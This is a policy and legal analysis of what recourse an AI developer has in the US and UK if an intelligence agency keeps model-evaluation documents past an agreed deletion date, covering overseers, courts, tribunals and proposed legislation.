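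Suppose a developer gives the NSA technical documents on September 1, 2026, and the agency signs an agreement to use them only to test the developer's model and to delete them by October 1. In December, at a meeting about something else, an NSA official mentions a detail that appears only in those documents. The developer suspects that the NSA kept the documents and that its intelligence staff are using them, though the official may just have remembered the detail. The developer also worries about theft, because federal systems that hold sensitive details of many models could become a target for attackers, as the Congressional Research Service pointed out.

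This developer can at least prove what the NSA promised, but a company that relied only on the White House's testing framework might not be able to quote the clause it thought the NSA had broken. Axios reported in September that officials had shown companies the final text but had not let them scan or photograph it, so the companies were essentially relying on memory.

### The American overseers

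| Who | What they can see | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| The NSA's lawyers | The agency's files | Advise staff that keeping or using the documents is unlawful |
| The NSA's civil liberties office | The agency's files, so far as its work requires | Advise the Director |
| The NSA's inspector general | The agency's records and staff | Investigate, recommend deletion and report to Congress |
| The Pentagon's senior intelligence oversight official | The records of all defense intelligence bodies | Investigate, report to the Secretary of War, and direct the NSA to preserve evidence |
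| The Justice Department | What agencies report to it and what its investigators obtain | Prosecute crimes and advise on what the rules mean |
| The congressional intelligence committees | What agencies must tell them and what they subpoena | Hold hearings, restrict funding and propose laws |
| The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Records of programs against terrorism | Advise and publish reports |

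The NSA Director, the Secretary of War and the president can order the deletion. Everyone listed in the table has to persuade one of them to do so, or persuade Congress to pass a law.

The developer would probably start with the NSA's lawyers, because they can get an answer fastest. They work for the agency and may have approved the use that the developer is complaining about. But they have good reason to take a deletion date seriously if the agency agreed to it in writing, because the NSA will want to evaluate the developer's next model too.

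The civil liberties office is a less natural place for a company to go. Its statute requires procedures for complaints from "individuals" who say the agency has violated their privacy or civil liberties. An engineer named in the documents fits that description, but a corporation worried about its training method doesn't clearly do so. The office also has fewer rules to apply than it once did. NSPM-11, the June memorandum on AI in national security, replaced a Biden-era memorandum that came with a framework banning some uses of AI and requiring extra scrutiny of others. The privacy group EPIC complains in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the new memorandum has no such framework.

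The inspector general is the best internal option. The president appoints this official with the Senate's consent, and the office accepts complaints from the public. Its investigators could check the access logs to see who opened the developer's documents after October 1 and interview those people. But the report would go to the Director and Congress, and the developer might never see it if the findings were classified.

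An inspector general's independence also depends on the president. In January 2025 Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others without the 30 days' notice to Congress that the law requires. That September, a federal judge ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone.

The Pentagon's oversight official receives reports of "questionable intelligence activities", which Defense Department rules define as intelligence activities that may violate a law, an executive order, a presidential directive or the department's own policy. Breach of contract is not on that list, so the developer would have to argue that breaking the agreement also violated the Defense Department's manual or Executive Order 14409, which calls for appropriate requirements on use.

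Complaining about late deletion may also delay it further, because both this official and the inspector general can direct the NSA to keep information for oversight. The developer should ask the NSA to block analysts' access to the documents during the investigation.

The Justice Department could prosecute an official who disclosed the developer's trade secrets to outsiders, but internal use is probably not a crime. The department would also defend the NSA if the developer sued, so the developer can hardly consider the department neutral.

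Congress is more promising. By law the executive branch must keep the two intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities and promptly report illegal ones. The developer can write to the committees, whose cleared staff can question the NSA about matters the agency would never discuss with a company. The committees can't order the NSA to delete a file, but they have leverage because they authorize its budget every year.

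Some members of Congress have struggled to get basic facts about the testing program. Senator Mark Warner is vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, yet in August he and four other Democrats asked six senior officials in a public letter which agencies decide what, and under which legal authorities. They also asked what "remedy and rebuttal process" companies have and how the government protects their confidential information (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). The senators were mainly concerned about restrictions on releasing models, such as June's export controls on Anthropic. None of the officials' offices immediately responded to a request for comment, according to CyberScoop's *Dem senators criticize Trump administration decisionmaking on AI security risks*.

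### A board with one member

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) is an independent agency with five seats. In late 2026 it appears to have one member, Beth Williams, the only one named in PCLOB's *Events and Press*. Trump fired the board's three Democratic members in January 2025. Two of them sued, and in May 2025 Judge Reggie Walton ruled their dismissals illegal, according to Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025).

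The ruling restored the board only briefly, because the appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, suspended the ruling in July 2025 in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025). In October the court put the appeal on hold until the Supreme Court ruled on the president's power to fire a member of the Federal Trade Commission, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025).

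Travis LeBlanc, one of the two who sued, told Hendrix in *Watching the Watchers* that the board needs at least three members to conduct business. It still publishes staff reports under rules from October 2024, when it had a quorum. An April 2026 staff report supported Section 702 surveillance. In Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026), Senator Ron Wyden dismissed that report as the work of the one remaining member, a former Trump appointee, and told people not to "fall for it".

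Even a full board would probably not help the developer. Under its statute, summarized in PolicyRisk's *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, the board reviews what the executive branch does to fight terrorism. Testing a commercial model for hacking ability is not counterterrorism, and a company's interest in its trade secrets is not a privacy or civil liberties interest.

### Why the surveillance court has no part

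The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court can hear only the kinds of cases that Congress has given it. These are mainly government applications to conduct surveillance, reviews of surveillance procedures, and challenges from companies that have received orders. In 2020 its appeals court held that it could not consider the American Civil Liberties Union's First Amendment request to read the surveillance court's secret opinions, because no statute gave it that power.

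A voluntary test needs no court application, so no judge approves its terms beforehand or receives reports of violations afterwards. If the NSA had intercepted the same documents under Section 702 and kept them too long, the government would have had to report the violation to the court, though the developer could not have brought the complaint itself.

### Suing the NSA

If the overseers don't help, the developer can sue, but its case will depend heavily on its signed agreement. The Defense Department's manual and Executive Order 14409 both state that they create no enforceable rights, and courts rarely let anyone sue over an agency's failure to follow its internal rules. In *United States v. Caceres* (1979), an IRS agent had recorded conversations without the approval that IRS rules required. The Supreme Court let prosecutors use the recordings because neither the Constitution nor a statute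 required those rules. The developer can, however, sue over a broken agreement, mostly for money.

The developer still has to show that the NSA committed a breach. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to Section 702 because the plaintiffs could only speculate that the government had intercepted their communications. The developer is better off because it can prove that the NSA received its documents. But a court will dismiss a claim that alleges too few facts to make a breach plausible, and one official's remark may not be enough.

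The developer would have trouble getting more evidence. The access logs are probably classified. An NSA employee who knows what happened can lawfully tell the inspector general or, through the proper procedure, the intelligence committees, but could commit a crime by telling the developer.

The last obstacle is the state secrets privilege, which lets the government withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security. The head of the department concerned must claim the privilege formally, and a judge must accept the claim. If the case can't continue fairly without the evidence, the judge dismisses it. Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, lost a lawsuit against the NSA this way in 2021. The appeals court thought Wikimedia had enough evidence for the case to proceed on its claim that the NSA was copying some of its communications, but ended the case because the agency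 could not defend itself without revealing secrets.

The privilege can also defeat a contract claim. In 1991 the Navy canceled a contract with McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics for a stealth aircraft, the A-12, and demanded $1.35 billion back. The companies answered that the government had withheld knowledge about stealth that they needed. Courts could not examine that defense without exposing secrets, so in *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011) the Supreme Court left both sides where they were when the lawsuit began, which meant the government couldn't recover its money and the companies couldn't recover damages. If an AI company sued over documents the NSA had kept, the same result would leave the documents with the NSA.

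The developer can improve its chances by claiming only that the NSA missed the deletion date. It would then need evidence only that a copy still existed on October 2. Proving that intelligence staff used the documents would require evidence about their operations, which the privilege protects. The government might argue that the copy's existence is secret as well, but that would be harder to believe, particularly if the agreement already required the NSA to certify the deletion in writing.

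### The British inspectors

Now suppose the developer gave the same documents to GCHQ, with the same deletion date, and has the same suspicion.

The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's inspectors can require GCHQ's staff to give them the documents and computer access they need, without waiting for a complaint. But the Commissioner mainly reviews the powers in the Investigatory Powers Act, which does not cover technical documents that a company hands over. The inspectors would look at a large set of customer conversations, because GCHQ needs a warrant to keep it. They would look at the developer's documents only if these came up in other work or if the prime minister used the existing power to direct the Commissioner to review how GCHQ handles evaluation material. Such a direction would be the easiest way to close this gap in oversight.

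Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee is even less useful for pursuing a complaint, because it doesn't investigate individual complaints. Its nine members examine the agencies' policies, spending and administration, and some past operations. A minister can refuse to let it see sensitive information, and the prime minister can have passages removed from its reports. It could hold a general inquiry into AI testing, as it did into bulk personal datasets before Parliament regulated them.

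### The Investigatory Powers Tribunal

The tribunal can hear the developer's own complaint. The Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 lets a person complain about anything an intelligence service has done in relation to that person's property or communications, and "person" includes an organization. The complaint does not have to involve a warrant or surveillance, so it can be about documents the developer provided willingly. There is no fee, and the developer has a year to complain, though the tribunal can allow longer.

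The developer also doesn't need to prove its suspicion before the tribunal investigates. The tribunal can reject frivolous complaints, but it investigates the rest. GCHQ must give it whatever it asks for, including secret files. The tribunal hears secret evidence without the developer or its lawyers present, sometimes with help from an independent lawyer who tests GCHQ's case. It can also hold a public hearing on assumed facts, in which both sides argue whether GCHQ's conduct would be lawful if the allegations were true.

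If the tribunal upholds the complaint, it can award compensation and order GCHQ to destroy records it holds about the developer. Otherwise, it normally tells the developer only that it has made no determination in the developer's favor. That could mean GCHQ deleted the documents on time or kept them lawfully.

The tribunal has ordered GCHQ to destroy material before. In June 2015, ruling on complaints from human rights organizations, it found that GCHQ had lawfully intercepted Amnesty International's emails but kept them longer than its internal rules allowed. Although nobody had looked at the emails after the deadline, the tribunal held that GCHQ had violated Amnesty's right to privacy and ordered it to destroy them. Two months earlier, it had ordered GCHQ to destroy confidential legal material about Sami al-Saadi, a Libyan dissident who had sued the British government over its part in his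 forced return to Libya and settled in 2012. The tribunal awarded no compensation in either case.

The Amnesty ruling helps our developer because it shows that missing a deadline to delete material can be unlawful even if nobody used the material. But GCHQ had set that deadline itself, and the case concerned private correspondence. No public ruling concerns a trade secret that a company volunteered.

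The developer could also argue that the signed promise to delete the documents by October 1 created a "legitimate expectation." The tribunal applies the same principles as a court reviewing a government decision, and under these a public body's clear promise can create an expectation that it must normally honor. This promise seems clear enough. But in the best-known case on this principle and national security, in 1984, the House of Lords held that GCHQ staff would ordinarily have had a right to be consulted before the government banned them from trade unions, but that national security outweighed it. The developer could reply that the government feared consulting the unions would lead to strikes, and that deleting a file on time carries no similar danger.

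The complaint about intelligence use is weaker. Section 19 of the Counter-Terrorism Act lets GCHQ use information for spying even if it obtained that information for defense, so the tribunal might see everything that happened and still find it lawful.

The developer could instead sue GCHQ for breach of contract in the ordinary courts. A 2013 law lets a judge in a civil case consider secret evidence in a closed hearing, where a security-cleared lawyer represents the company's interests but can't tell it what the evidence was. This is hard on the company, but an American court might have dismissed the same case.

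### Criticism of the secrecy

Most critics of the American program focus more on how the government judges models than on what it keeps. Two articles in Tech Policy Press are typical. In one, *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) objects that the order requires no unclassified reports to Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs. She adds that nobody can get the benchmark's criteria or results through freedom of information requests. Her account of the order is fair, though the NSA's general duties to inform the intelligence committees still apply.

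De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that governments may reasonably review dangerous models before release. She wants a company that disagrees with a decision to get a written explanation and be able to appeal to a different government authority. If the reviewers failed to publish required reports, they would have to notify an inspector general or Congress, and the program could eventually expire unless reauthorized. Our developer would not learn what happened to its documents by appealing a decision about a model's status, but the same authority could also hear complaints about the documents.

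In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, October 2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA Director helps set the standard for a covered frontier model and then decides which models meet it. She proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centers, such as MITRE and MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to assess models against the standard. These centers already have secure buildings and cleared experts, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision. NIST would publish criteria for the "trusted partners" that get models early.

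The centers would be independent of the developers, but less clearly independent of the NSA. One that Liu names, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing, has long done research for the agency on codes and ciphers. The proposal would also give another organization access to the developer's secrets. The arrangement would help our developer most if the center kept the documents and gave the NSA only its conclusions, because the agency would then have no copy to keep past the deadline.

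Some criticism came from the president's own party. In a letter, the office of Sen. Budd, a Republican, supports the NSA's role in testing but asks the White House to let CAISI publish its research where possible. It says CAISI's public reports on DeepSeek's models helped American companies avoid insecure Chinese models.

### The administration's reasons

The administration has not fully explained why it is keeping the framework private. The order does not classify the framework, but when asked about it, an unnamed White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". That answer gives no reason for keeping it private.

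Security is a better reason to hide test results. The order to CAISI to pause its public reports came amid concern that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons, according to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. An attacker might use a detailed report on a model's capabilities to decide which model to use. Hickok herself notes that a classified benchmark keeps adversaries from learning which attacks the government can detect.

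None of this justifies hiding the terms on use and deletion. A foreign spy would learn almost nothing from a rule that the NSA must delete a company's documents after 30 days. The administration and some companies may want to negotiate different terms for each developer, but the administration could still publish a standard set of minimum terms. Export-control officials similarly publish technical thresholds while keeping some of their methods classified.

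### Bills before Congress

No bill introduced in 2026 appears to specifically address what intelligence agencies may do with evaluation material. The closest is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced in July with sponsors from both parties. It was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Lori Trahan, its leading Democratic sponsor, argues that AI oversight "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned", according to Nolan.

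The bill would require developers to publish reports on new models but let them remove trade secrets, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). PolicyRisk's *HR9925* (2026) explains that assessment reports developers gave the civilian regulator would be exempt from freedom of information requests. Neither protection would limit what an agency does with secrets it already has.

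A 2015 law already limits how the government may use the cyberthreat information that companies share with it. Congress could extend that rule to AI testing and require the NSA to certify each deletion to its inspector general. To give developers more recourse than complaining to another official, Congress would also have to let companies sue when the NSA broke the rule, which the 2015 law does not do.
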